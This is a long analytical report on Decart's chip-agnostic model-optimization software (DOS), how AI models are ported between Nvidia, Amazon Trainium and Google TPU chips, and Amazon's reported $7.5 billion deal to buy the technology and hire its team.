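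The engineers therefore can't just compare two texts. They can compare the numbers each layer produces, allowing for small differences, and then run benchmarks to check the model's overall quality. A live video model also needs long test runs to check for drift.

As the last step, the engineers have to retune the number of users per batch, the tile sizes and the way the KV cache is stored, because the best settings depend on the chip. A new version of the model or compiler can also change the best settings.

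| Step | What general tools now handle | What still needs specialists |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch code | Most standard models | Parts that depend on Nvidia-only libraries |
| Custom kernels | Common operations, from Amazon's library | Unusual operations and those that limit speed |
| Splitting across chips | Models that vLLM supports | New kinds of model and live deadlines |
| Number formats | Conversion between formats | Restoring lost quality |
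| Checking outputs | Benchmarks and numerical comparisons | Finding the cause of a difference |
| Retuning | Compiler optimization, profiling | Much of the remaining speed |

### What Decart promises

Decart calls DOS "hardware-agnostic from the ground up" on its product page. The company says DOS tunes each model to every chip it runs on, so customers can use whichever chip is cheapest, easiest to get or best suited to the work.

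That choice is worth more if porting is quick. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on GPUs and could save 30% by switching chips. If porting takes six months, it misses out on $1.8 million in savings, and by then it may want to use a newer model. If porting takes three weeks, it misses out on about $200,000.

Decart claims to have cut the time needed to optimize a model for a new chip from months to a few weeks, SiliconANGLE reported in May 2026. This is the only general porting time the company has given. Decart has not said how many engineers the work takes, what speed they reach or whether anyone had already prepared DOS for the chip, so the estimate could describe either a complex port by a large team or a simple one by a single engineer.

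### Lucy, Cogito and Google's chips

Lucy is the best-documented case. TechBriefly reported that Decart spent months optimizing it for Trainium. Decart also continued to use Nvidia hardware. In the Comcast trial, Lucy responded in less than 35 milliseconds on Nvidia hardware, according to Globes' *Nvidia invests about $100m in Israel AI co Decart*.

Decart can therefore run the Lucy line on two makers' chips. But Decart owns Lucy, can retrain it, and says it adapted the model's architecture to Trainium. A customer with a finished model may not have the training data or the budget to do the same. Decart has not said whether the Nvidia and Trainium versions use the same weights.

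Cogito is better evidence of how easily the software can move a model between chips, because it serves models that other companies designed. Decart describes a mixed fleet in which Trainium provides cheap throughput and Nvidia's Blackwell chips run the largest configurations. Cogito chooses the chip, and the developer uses the same interface either way.

Cogito automatically routes a request in a fraction of a second, but only to chips on which the requested model already works. Porting the model to those chips is a separate step that may have taken weeks.

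One of Cogito's models, Kimi K2.6, runs on Nvidia's B300, and Decart's catalogue lists another version for the TPU, the AI chip Google designs for its own data centers. Decart's overview of the fleet leaves out TPUs, so they may play only a small part in the service. The documentation does not show which of Cogito's models run on Trainium.

Decart has published less about Google's chips than about Amazon's. Its main figure for Google's TPUs is an eightfold gain in tokens per second over an unnamed baseline. Such a gain would show that tuning made a program faster on a TPU, but not how long it took to move the program there or how its performance compared with that on a GPU.

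### Automation or skilled staff?

According to Decart, its engineers planned and wrote Lucy's Trainium kernels themselves. This suggests that moving a model to another chip depends more on engineers than on software, although Decart markets DOS as a product. Contrary Research similarly notes that Modular built a separate runtime to speed up models, while Decart relies on custom optimizations at the model level.

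Odyssey's engineers matched Decart's 80% MFU without DOS, but Amazon has not said how long they took.

Decart may have needed months for Lucy and only weeks for later models because some of the work carries over. Engineers have to measure a chip's behavior only once, and other models can reuse a good attention kernel. If the groundwork takes 12 weeks and each model then takes three, the first port takes 15 weeks, but ten ports average 4.2 weeks each. The savings would come partly from software and partly from what the engineers learned.

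Most likely, specialists do the difficult parts with tools that get better with each port. Decart could settle the question by publishing the engineering hours spent on several ports, including one done by a customer working alone.

### PyTorch, vLLM and cross-chip compilers

Many customers can now move a model without DOS. Chen and Patel note that Anthropic already runs Claude in production on Trainium2 and Trainium3, though it had years of help from Annapurna. For companies without such help, the progress of PyTorch and vLLM matters more. Chen and Patel judged Amazon's PyTorch software far less mature than CUDA, but they also reported that Amazon uses up to 80,000 physical cores for automated quality control and that AI coding agents help its team improve the software quickly.

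Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in some of SemiAnalysis' public language model tests, according to Chen and colleagues. That comparison uses the total cost of owning the hardware, not the price that a cloud customer pays. It still weakens the case for a special porting product for popular language models. DOS is more useful for unusual models, or for customers who need more speed than the standard software provides.

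Nvidia also argues that customers who stay with its chips can usually use new methods from the first day, because developers built many of the most popular open-source AI tools on CUDA. The company says software updates made DeepSeek V4, a large Chinese language model, up to five times as fast on Blackwell in about a month.

If so, the GPU version of a model keeps getting faster while a company ports the model to Trainium. Suppose Trainium costs 30% less per token at the start. If the GPU version then becomes five times as fast and the Trainium version does not improve, Trainium will cost 3.5 times as much per token. Amazon's software is improving too, with a claimed gain of up to 2.5 times in two months for one model. The fivefold and 2.5-fold gains are both best cases from companies that sell chips.

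Cross-chip compilers address the problem at a lower level. Google's XLA compiler takes a graph of a model's operations and generates code for the target chip. Google relies on it for TPUs, and it can also target GPUs. This makes a model easier to move because the developer describes the calculation and leaves the kernels to the compiler, but the compiler may not find the best schedule for a new operation.

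Triton, a Python-based language from OpenAI, gives the programmer more control. The programmer writes a kernel in terms of blocks of data, and the compiler decides how a GPU's threads share the work. The same source code can run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but the fastest block size may differ between them. Trainium is harder to support because its software also has to manage the SRAM and divide work among four kinds of engine.

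Start-ups are trying to sell better versions of such tools. Qualcomm, which makes mobile chips, agreed in June 2026 to buy one of the best known, Modular, for $4 billion, according to Contrary Research. In November, Luminal announced $23 million in funding for software meant to weaken CUDA's hold on developers (Wheatley, 2026, *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup*). Decart, like Modular, had sold its software as a way to use several makers' chips before a chip maker agreed to buy the technology.

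### Kernels written by AI

AI agents could speed up porting more than another compiler would, because they can do work that now requires specialists. They are well suited to writing kernels because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the same answer as the old one and then time it. An agent can therefore try many versions without waiting for a person to judge each one.

*AccelOpt*, the system of language models that improves NKI kernels, raised the average throughput of its test kernels from 49% to 61% of peak on the first-generation Trainium and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2, making a typical kernel roughly a quarter to a third faster. The system started from working Trainium kernels, so the test covered tuning but not translating CUDA code. The test dates from 2025, and AI models have become much better at programming since.

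Amazon's agents for writing kernels and moving models serve its own chips. The start-up Infinity, by contrast, raised $15 million for Ignition, an agent meant to get models running on any AI chip within days, according to Dina (2026), in *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready*. That target isn't directly comparable to Decart's few weeks, because getting a model to run is easier than getting it close to the chip's peak speed.

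These agents could erode Decart's advantage if they learn to do what its engineers do. Decart could also use the agents, giving them its existing kernels as examples and its models of each chip as a guide. People would still have to decide how much error is acceptable and whether a faster version of a video model looks as good as the original.

### Why did Nvidia invest?

Globes reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had invested about $100 million in Decart. At a valuation of $4 billion to $4.5 billion, that would buy 2.2% to 2.5% of the company. A stake that small would not normally let Nvidia decide which chips Decart supported.

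In the funding announcement, Decart said that Nvidia's investment supported its combined work on hardware, model architecture and products, and that its world models used Nvidia's computing platform. Decart did not address the apparent conflict with Nvidia's interest in keeping customers on its own chips. But DOS also makes Nvidia's GPUs faster and therefore a better buy. Nvidia has given a similar reason for its start-up investments in general, saying that they add to its own research on software, systems and semiconductors.

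Outside observers explain Nvidia's stake in other ways. Globes connects it to Nvidia's efforts to strengthen its position at every level of AI, from hardware to models, and notes that Nvidia had already bought several Israeli companies that make models run more efficiently. The Next Web (2026), in *Decart raises $300M to put a real-time world model in front of Amazon’s chips*, notes that Nvidia can recover money through chip sales. In many of Nvidia's smaller deals, the start-up agrees to use its GPUs for years, so some of the investment returns as revenue.

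ActuIA's *Why Nvidia is Betting on Decart* considers whether Nvidia invested defensively, to keep some influence over software that helps rival chips. It finds that the sales explanation better fits Nvidia's usual practice, but the published terms of the Decart round include no commitment to buy GPUs, which leaves both explanations without direct support. By The Next Web's count, Nvidia had committed more than $40 billion to AI companies in 2026 by May, about 400 times its reported stake in Decart, so it may not have needed a strategy specific to DOS to invest.

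Nvidia's interest grew that summer, when it reportedly bid $7 billion to $8 billion for the whole company, more than Anthropic was offering, according to Contrary Research. i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to reopen talks after Anthropic walked away. Nvidia apparently did not think keeping DOS away from Amazon was worth that price by then, or something else prevented a deal.

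Decart had its own reasons to work with competing chipmakers. Dean Leitersdorf told Calcalist in December 2025 that "customers don't care what chip we use" and that the goal was to run video as fast and cheaply as possible. Supporting several makers' chips also made Decart less dependent on Nvidia, which was its supplier, its investor and a competitor in world models.

Nvidia has since shown more willingness to work with rival hardware. According to The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership*, it plans to invest in d-Matrix, which designs competing AI chips, as part of an effort to make Nvidia's technology compatible with other designers' chips. A customer who adds such a chip to an Nvidia system might keep buying Nvidia's other products, whereas one who moves entirely to Trainium would not.

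## What did Amazon agree to buy in November 2026, and how will the team join Annapurna Labs?

Amazon announced on 23 November that it would buy DOS and hire the team behind it, but would not get Decart's AI models ("Amazon to purchase Decart's AI optimization technology"). It disclosed few other terms. Much of the financial detail comes from the Israeli press, especially Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), which does not name its sources.

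| Point | What Amazon announced | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The proprietary technology behind DOS | Bloomberg's source: no AI models |
| People | Three founders and a team of researchers and engineers | i24NEWS: about 100 employees at Decart |
| Price | No figure | Bloomberg: about $7.5 billion; Globes: more than $7.5 billion |
| Payment | No details | Calcalist: cash and stock in installments; Globes: shares |
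| Conditions | Regulatory clearance and other customary conditions | Globes: targets over five years, and founders who stay that long |

### The price and who would receive it

Amazon is more likely to be paying with a mix of cash and shares than with shares alone. Four days before the announcement, Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026) predicted a payment in cash and shares, with incentives tied to targets. Globes later described a deal in shares, but the same article estimated the founders' tax bill as if Amazon were paying entirely in cash. i24NEWS cites a Calcalist report that also describes a mix of cash and shares.

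If Amazon fixed the number of shares when it signed, their value will move with its stock price. Shares worth $1 billion at signing would be worth $1.3 billion if the price rose 30% before Amazon delivered them. If Amazon instead promised a dollar amount, it would deliver fewer shares after such a rise.

The final price could also be lower than $7.5 billion. The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL*, a digest of Israeli press reports, describes the deal as worth "up to" that sum, perhaps because Amazon can withhold some of the money if the team misses a target. No outlet has reported what the targets are. They might concern sales, Trainium's speed, or how many people stay. A speed target would need a precise baseline, which most of Decart's published speed-ups lack.

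The three founders hold about 64% of Decart and stand to share $4.8 billion, according to Globes. That is 64% of $7.5 billion. *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים* (גלעד, 2026), in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, reports that about 100 employees would share some $450 million, an average of $4.5 million each. The rest would go mainly to investors.

| Shareholders | Share of Decart | Part of $7.5 billion |
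|---|---|---|
| Three founders | 64% | $4.8 billion |
| Employees | 6% | $450 million |
| Others, mainly investors | 30% | $2.25 billion |

On the same basis, Nvidia's estimated stake of 2.2% to 2.5% would bring it about $167 million to $188 million.

These estimates are rough because they treat the deal as a sale of the whole company. When a company sells its technology, the buyer normally pays the company, which may have to pay taxes and debts before passing the money on to shareholders. Some investors may also have a right to be paid first. But the shareholders would still own whatever remains of Decart.

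To collect the full amount, the founders must stay at Amazon for five years, and they will receive most of their money in the later years. Globes calls this period exceptionally long, since founders often leave a buyer as soon as their contracts allow. These terms suggest that Amazon wants the founders' future work at least as much as the existing code, which fits the evidence that porting a model still depends heavily on Decart's specialists.

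Amazon has not said how many other people will move. Deutscher describes a plan to hire Decart's technical staff, which would leave out people in sales, marketing and administration. Amazon also has not said whether it will offer every researcher and engineer a job, or what will happen to the other employees.

### How Decart came to sell to Amazon

Nvidia held the first serious talks with Decart in August 2026, according to i24NEWS, but the founders preferred to sell to Anthropic, even though Nvidia had reportedly offered more. On 14 August, Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026) reported that Nvidia had left the talks and that Amazon, SpaceX and Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, were interested in the auction. All three use AI chips on a large scale, so each could have used DOS to get more out of its own hardware.

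Anthropic went furthest, negotiating a price of roughly $6 billion, to be paid entirely in Anthropic stock. It had nearly finished due diligence, a buyer's inspection of a company's finances, contracts and technology, when it withdrew in early September. Its reasons are not public, so we can infer little about the quality of DOS from the withdrawal.

One attraction of payment in Anthropic stock was that the company's stock market listing could have made the founders' shares easy to sell, as גלעד (2026) points out in *אמזון או אנתרופיק*, also from the Hebrew edition of Globes. The Amazon deal also differs in when the money arrives and in the conditions for employees.

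Decart then tried to revive the talks with Nvidia, which declined, and spent about two months negotiating with Amazon. During that time, an i24NEWS headline after Anthropic's withdrawal mentioned a price of $5.5 billion, and on 11 October the Wall Street Journal reported talks at about $7 billion. The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company commented.

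The companies signed the deal on the night of 22 November, according to The Yeshiva World, and Amazon announced it the next day. Globes had expected Amazon to present it at its re:Invent conference on 30 November.

The final price is about a quarter higher than Anthropic's offer, even though Amazon is not getting the models. It is unclear from these figures which offer was worth more to the founders, because Anthropic was reportedly offering its own stock, which has since gone public, while Amazon would pay over five years and might not pay the full amount.

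Nafea Bshara, the Annapurna co-founder who had praised Lucy 2's performance in May, led the negotiations for Amazon, according to Globes. Annapurna's engineers had worked with Decart since 2025, so Amazon could judge the team from direct experience that outsiders lack. The $7.5 billion Amazon was willing to pay suggests that it was impressed, but the price does not measure how well DOS works.

### Where the team would sit in Amazon

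According to Globes, Amazon is buying the technology through Annapurna Labs and will integrate it into Trainium and Inferentia. Dina also cites Globes, not Amazon, for Annapurna's role in the purchase. Decart has published no results for Inferentia, but the team could probably reuse some of its Trainium methods there because the two chip lines are closely related.

Annapurna belongs to a larger organization under Peter DeSantis, whom Amazon put in charge of its chip design, AI models and quantum computing in December 2025. KIRO 7's *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology* (2026) gives his title as senior vice president for all three. If the Decart team joins Annapurna, it will share a senior executive with the people who train Amazon's own models.

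That arrangement suits Decart's engineers, who made Lucy fast partly by changing the model to fit the chip. Such changes are hard when another company owns the model. Inside DeSantis's organization, they could ask the model developers to change the width of a layer, or ask the chip designers for a faster instruction. Amazon has not announced any such projects.

Amazon has described the team's future work only in general terms. In a one-sentence summary on its news site, Amazon says it aims to "further optimize its inference" and improve the performance of its chips, so that customers can train and run models faster and more cheaply. DeSantis also mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the results. This kind of training requires a lot of inference because the model has to generate every attempt.

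The team could work outside Annapurna, because the aim is to improve inference. Amazon runs models for customers in Bedrock, for example, and rents out Nvidia GPUs as well as its own chips. The founders might report to Bshara, report directly to DeSantis or lead separate groups. The team will still most likely join Annapurna, because Bshara negotiated the deal and his engineers already know the team.

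Decart's engineers would then work alongside the developers of Neuron, which overlaps with DOS in several places.

| Part of the work | DOS | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Tools for kernels, and megakernels for Lucy | NKI and a library of finished kernels |
| Compiler | "Proprietary compilers", not described further | Amazon's compiler for Trainium |
| Runtime | Tuning, but no runtime described in detail | Amazon's runtime |
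| Model design | Changes to a model's architecture to suit the chip | Mostly left to the customer |
| Chips | Nvidia, Google and Amazon | Amazon only |

One way Amazon could combine DOS with Neuron is to merge Decart's engineers into the Neuron team and add their kernels and compiler methods to Neuron's regular releases. Any Trainium customer could then use them without knowing they came from DOS. This would take longer, because code written for one video model would have to work for many others and keep working after each update.

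The team could instead remain a separate group that tunes the most important models by hand. This would be closer to what Decart did for Lucy and would probably bring results sooner, but only for the models the team had time to work on. Or the engineers could help design future chips. Annapurna brought out three generations of Trainium between 2020 and the end of 2025, so the founders' five-year commitment could cover at least two more.

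Amazon has not said which of these it intends, whether it will keep the DOS name, when customers might see the first results, or where the team will work. According to Globes, Anthropic might have needed to open its first Israeli research center if it had bought Decart. Amazon can place the team with Annapurna, which began in Israel and still has engineers there.

### Lucy, Oasis and the rest of Decart

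Lucy and Oasis are outside the deal, but they may be hard to run without what Amazon is buying. Both run on DOS, and the people who built them are among those due to leave. After the sale, Decart would need either a license from Amazon to keep using DOS or a replacement for it. The sale agreement may include a license, but neither company has said so.

Decart has not announced whether it will hire new engineers to maintain the models, sell them to another company or shut them down. Businesses use Lucy for live shopping, virtual try-on, advertising and games, according to the news site Verdict, so an interruption would affect them. An undated version of Decart's product page advertises Lucy 2.6, so the company has continued to develop the line.

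The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026) suggests that the exclusion of Oasis may reflect pressure on the value of companies that build world models. It also notes that Decart has not disclosed its revenue or number of paying customers.

The argument is weak, because Amazon left out Lucy as well. A simpler explanation is that Amazon wanted software for its chips and already had its own group developing models. 虎嗅网 itself reports that another chip maker, AMD, had agreed to pay $8.2 billion for the world-model company World Labs about two months earlier.

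The future of Cogito is even less clear. News accounts of the deal do not mention it. Decart was still publishing a catalogue of Cogito's models in early December, so the announcement did not immediately end the service. But Cogito also depends on DOS, and Amazon already has a similar service in Bedrock. Amazon could absorb Cogito, license the software back to Decart or let the service close.

### Existing licensees and other chips

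Companies that license DOS would have Amazon as their new supplier. Some of them are cloud providers, and any that compete with Amazon may not want to rely on it for software that controls how efficiently their own chips run. They may also worry about what Decart's engineers learned about their models and hardware while tuning them.

The existing contracts may require Amazon to continue support for a time, prevent it from using confidential information, or let customers cancel if DOS changes hands. These terms are not public.

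Support for other companies' chips is also in doubt. Before the deal, Decart's home page, *The Live AI Lab the World Runs On*, advertised DOS for all three makers' chips. Amazon has not promised to continue that support.

Amazon has more reason to keep supporting Nvidia's GPUs than Google's TPUs. AWS rents Nvidia GPUs to its customers, so software that improves their performance would be useful to Amazon. AWS does not rent out TPUs, and improving them would mainly help Google, a competitor in cloud computing and AI chips. Even if Amazon stops selling DOS for TPUs, Decart's engineers could apply what they learned from them to Trainium, which also relies on large matrix units and software-controlled memory.

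Amazon also plans to sell Trainium outside its own data centers, according to *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026). Many buyers would already own Nvidia GPUs. Amazon could offer them one set of tools for both kinds of chip, or use DOS only to help them move models to Trainium.

### Regulatory clearance

The deal was still awaiting clearance on 30 November, according to Peddie. 虎嗅网 described it as complete the same day, probably meaning that the companies had signed the agreement. Amazon has not named the regulators that must approve the deal. It also gave no expected completion date, according to the Japanese news report *アマゾン、AI新興Decartの最適化技術を買い取りへ 共同創業者3人と研究陣も移籍* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

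Until the deal closes, Decart owns DOS and employs the team. The two companies can keep working together on Trainium as supplier and customer, but Amazon cannot yet manage Decart's engineers as part of Annapurna. If regulators block the purchase, Decart will keep its technology and staff, but its customers will know it tried to sell both.

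## What could Annapurna Labs gain, and what could limit the gain?

Amazon expects the deal, if regulators clear it, to help both its chips and its AI models. According to Deutscher, Peter DeSantis, who runs both businesses, spoke of better training, faster inference and lower costs, but he gave no figures. Trainium3 was already doing well in an outside test that same week, and no public account credits Decart with any part of that result.

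### More output from the same chips

Suppose the programs on a group of Trainium chips average 40% of the rated speed, and Decart's engineers raise this to 50%. The same chips could then do 25% more work (50 ÷ 40 = 1.25), or Amazon could do the original work with 20% fewer chips. Schultz says price-performance improved by up to 40% from Trainium2 to Trainium3, so this software gain would be more than half as large as that improvement.

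Amazon's share of the gain depends on what it sells. In Bedrock, which already runs most of its inference on Trainium, Amazon sells the output of AI models, so getting more output from each chip lowers its costs. But customers who rent chips by the hour can use faster software to do the same work with fewer chips. Amazon then earns less from them, unless the lower cost attracts more work. That seems likely for now, since Anthropic has committed to using up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity and OpenAI to two.

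### What gain would match the price?

Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a Trainium3 chip costs a large cloud company about $1.05 an hour to own. A million chips would therefore cost this much a year:

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × $1.05 ≈ $9.2 billion

Over three years, the cost is $27.6 billion. The software would have to raise the fleet's output by 27% (7.5 ÷ 27.6) for the extra output to be worth the reported price of $7.5 billion. The required percentage would be smaller for a larger fleet.

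| Trainium3 chips | Cost over three years | Extra output needed | Utilization needed, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $27.6 billion | 27% | 51% |
| 2 million | $55 billion | 14% | 45% |
| 5 million | $138 billion | 5.4% | 42% |

The bottom row is plausible. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the seven gigawatts that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to would power about 4.7 million chips. Some of those chips will be from later generations.

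The table assumes that the better software reaches every chip on the first day. If it takes a year to arrive, a fleet of one million chips would need a gain of 41% over the remaining two years. If it reaches only a quarter of a five-million-chip fleet, those chips would need a gain of 22% instead of 5.4%. The table also assumes that customers want the extra output. If they don't, Amazon can save money only by running fewer chips, and the fleet of one million would need a gain of 37%.

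The price should reflect only improvements that Annapurna would not have made anyway. Its engineers are improving Neuron quickly on their own, with a claimed gain of up to 2.5 times in two months for one language model.

Amazon could also use DOS on its Nvidia GPUs. AWS plans to deploy two million more of them over the next two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.31 an hour for Nvidia's GB300, two million GPUs would cost about $40 billion a year, and a gain of about 6% would match the purchase price over three years. But many GPU customers bring their own software, so Amazon would have trouble collecting that gain. The gain would also do little for Annapurna.

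### Faster training and inference for Amazon's models

Schultz reports that DeSantis said Amazon's investment in chips can give its own models an advantage in performance and cost. Decart's engineers could add to that advantage by speeding up reinforcement learning. For example, if generating the model's attempts takes 70% of a training run and becomes 25% faster, the whole run takes 14% less time.

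Amazon's model developers already make some choices with the hardware in mind. Ergo, a language model Amazon released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) call its design very conservative but point out an unusual step, ReLU², which they say no other open frontier model uses. ReLU² replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest. It is easy to fuse with other operations, needs fewer weights than the usual alternative, and lets software skip some of the arithmetic on the zeros.

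Decart's engineers made similar choices for Lucy, so they could help with Ergo's successors. They also have experience with diffusion models, which Amazon uses in Prime 360, the highlight technology for its basketball coverage. Amazon (2026) says Trainium suits these models because it processes large blocks of data quickly.

### Trainium3SR

Amazon announced Trainium3SR at re:Invent on the same day as Ergo. The system pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that relies on SRAM. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) explains that Trainium3 processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the new chip generates the answer, which requires constant memory access. Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and Amazon plans to add capacity over the coming months.

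A rough calculation shows why SRAM helps. If Ergo stores each weight in four bits, the 55 billion weights it uses per token take up 27.5 gigabytes. Reading them 2,200 times a second for one user requires about 60 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, as much as the HBM of twelve Trainium3 chips can supply. Methods such as speculative decoding would reduce the bandwidth needed.

Small delays also matter more at 2,200 tokens a second, when each token takes 0.45 milliseconds. A hypothetical model with 60 layers would have 7.6 microseconds per layer, so a fixed delay of five microseconds in each layer would take up most of that time. Decart faced the same kind of problem with live video and solved it partly by using megakernels and keeping intermediate results in SRAM.

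However, no public source links Trainium3SR to Decart. SemiAnalysis described the system to paying clients in early October, so its design predates the purchase agreement, though Decart might have influenced it during the earlier collaboration. The two also use SRAM differently. Decart still fetched Lucy's weights from HBM, while Trainium3SR is meant to avoid such transfers when generating an answer.

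### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the third-quarter 2026 earnings call that Amazon would start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Until now, customers have only been able to rent Trainium through AWS. Annapurna already reports to Jassy through DeSantis, not through the head of AWS, and has its own profit and loss account. Xie and colleagues think Amazon can make a strong case for outside sales because competing chip sellers charge such large markups.

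Peddie connects these sales to the Decart deal, arguing that they make ease of use more important. A company with Trainium chips in its own data center needs software that its own staff can install, tune and repair. Annapurna's engineers could help a few large buyers directly, as they did with Anthropic, but not hundreds of smaller ones.

Amazon had begun to address this before the deal. Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, says that 85% of AI researchers and developers write code in PyTorch, which they can now run on Trainium through TorchNeuron. DOS would be more useful for the next step, making that code run fast.

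Outside buyers would benefit most easily if Amazon added Decart's kernels to Neuron. If DOS is mainly a set of tools for Decart's own specialists, Amazon would first have to turn it into a product that others can use.

### Advice on future chips

Neither Amazon nor Decart has announced that the team will help design chips, but doing so would fit the way Annapurna works. In an account of a talk DeSantis gave in September, Amazon (2026) says it designs its chips using data from its own and its customers' real workloads instead of benchmarks. Decart could supply unusually detailed data of this kind. Its engineers could use their cycle-level models of chips to estimate how much a faster exponential instruction or a larger SRAM would speed up a particular AI model.

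The next chip, Trainium4, is probably too far along for major changes. Amazon announced it in December 2025 and updated its specifications a year later. According to Haranas, it will have ten times Trainium3's computing power for four-bit numbers, five times its memory bandwidth, and twice its memory capacity and power efficiency. Amazon says the chip's performance has exceeded its projections and expects the first systems to enter production in the second half of 2027.

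Decart's engineers could still write software for Trainium4. Its four-bit computing power grows twice as much as its memory bandwidth, so a program will have to do twice as many operations on each byte it fetches to use the chip fully. Reusing data in SRAM, one of Decart's specialties, will therefore matter more. The engineers' advice on hardware would mostly affect the generation after Trainium4, and Amazon would see the results only years from now.

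### How well does Trainium3 do without DOS?

On 25 November, two days after announcing the deal, Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to AgentX, the SemiAnalysis test that replays real coding sessions. In these sessions, a model reads files, uses tools and sometimes starts smaller helper agents. The first dataset came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output, according to Faisal.

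The test ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a Chinese language model with 744 billion weights, in a four-bit format on vLLM. It measured how many tokens each system produced per dollar at different speeds per user, using SemiAnalysis' estimates of ownership costs. A system counted as reaching a given speed only if it served about 90% of users at least that fast.

Trainium3 produced up to 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports the same result but puts a lead of only 4% in its headline, without defining it. The 4% is probably the lead in output per chip, because a GB300 costs 2.31 ÷ 1.05 = 2.2 times as much per hour as a Trainium3 chip, and 2.28 ÷ 2.2 is about 1.04.

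| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The 4% lead thus matches the best result per chip. At the other speeds, a Trainium3 chip produced slightly less than a GB300. Most of the advantage therefore comes from Trainium3's low cost. Chen and colleagues credit the chip's design as well as Amazon's cheap supply chain. The table is consistent with that, since a cheaper chip would normally produce much less.

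Outside buyers would get only part of the advantage, because Amazon will presumably add a profit margin. If they paid twice Amazon's cost per chip-hour, the best lead would shrink from 2.28 to 1.14. A 25% gain from better software would then raise it to about 1.4, which could influence a buyer's decision.

SemiAnalysis credited Trainium3's result partly to a method called wide expert parallelism. GLM uses only some of its weights, grouped into "experts", for each token. The method spreads the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer weights. No public account of the AgentX result mentions Decart, though Annapurna may have learned something from Decart since 2025 that helped. Still, the result suggests Amazon could make Trainium3 competitive for an important language workload before it owned DOS.

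The test also revealed a weakness that Decart might be able to fix. When both systems ran at peak performance, Trainium3 took 4.5 seconds to produce the first token and the GB300 took 1.8, according to EconoTimes. Both figures are for the 90th percentile, so most requests were faster. But if an agent made 50 requests in a row and each was that slow, the total wait would be 135 seconds longer on Trainium3 than on the GB300. Before producing the first token, the chip has to process the new part of the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, as live video does.

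### Competition from Vera Rubin

Nvidia has already brought out Vera Rubin, a successor to the GB300. Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 better per dollar than every other chip except Vera Rubin. Faisal reports that, by Nvidia's own figures, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

Better software for Trainium3 could not easily close a gap of that size. To become 3.3 times as fast on the same hardware, a program would have to go from about 30% of the hardware's maximum speed to 100%. Amazon's main answer is Trainium4, which will not arrive until the second half of 2027.

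The figure of 3.3 needs checking, though. Trainium3 is about twice as good per dollar as the GB300, so a figure of 3.3 would make Vera Rubin more than six times as good. Yet AWS, which began renting out Vera Rubin systems on 1 December, puts their inference performance at 2.5 times that of the GB300. Nvidia may have used faster serving software than the GB300 test did, or different settings. SemiAnalysis also calls the Trainium3 results an "official preview" that may change as it continues to validate them.

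### Does tuning for video help language models?

GeekRadar considers Lucy's faster processing on Trainium a concrete reason for a chip designer to buy Decart's software. But that result is for one video model, and Amazon's largest Trainium customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly run language models. Without a published speed for DOS on a language model, outsiders can only guess whether Decart's methods would also speed up language models.

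Some of Decart's methods for video would probably also speed up language models. Reading a long prompt, like generating video, requires large matrix multiplications and a lot of attention computation. If a server spends 40% of its time reading prompts and Decart's methods make that part 1.5 times as fast, the server's total output would rise by about 15%. The methods would help less with generating the answer, and Amazon now has a separate chip for that.

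Decart may also have little to add for the largest customers. Anthropic has worked with Annapurna for years and has strong reasons to do its own tuning of Claude. If Decart's engineers found even a 5% improvement, it would apply to more than a million chips, but Anthropic would have to give them access to its models.

### How long would the gain last?

Tuning by hand loses its value when the model or the chip changes. Suppose engineers take three weeks to make a model 25% faster. If customers use that model for 26 weeks, the average speedup over that period is 22%. If a new version replaces it after eight weeks, the average falls to 16%. Engineers could avoid some of this loss by starting before a model's release, which would be easiest with Amazon's own models.

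Trainium4 will bring more work, because kernels tuned for Trainium3 may not use the new chip's extra computing power well. Dina reports that, according to Dean Leitersdorf, Amazon offers Decart "the scale, the customers, and the infrastructure" to move faster than it could alone. But more customers also mean more models to tune, so the team will have to automate its methods or choose carefully which models to work on.

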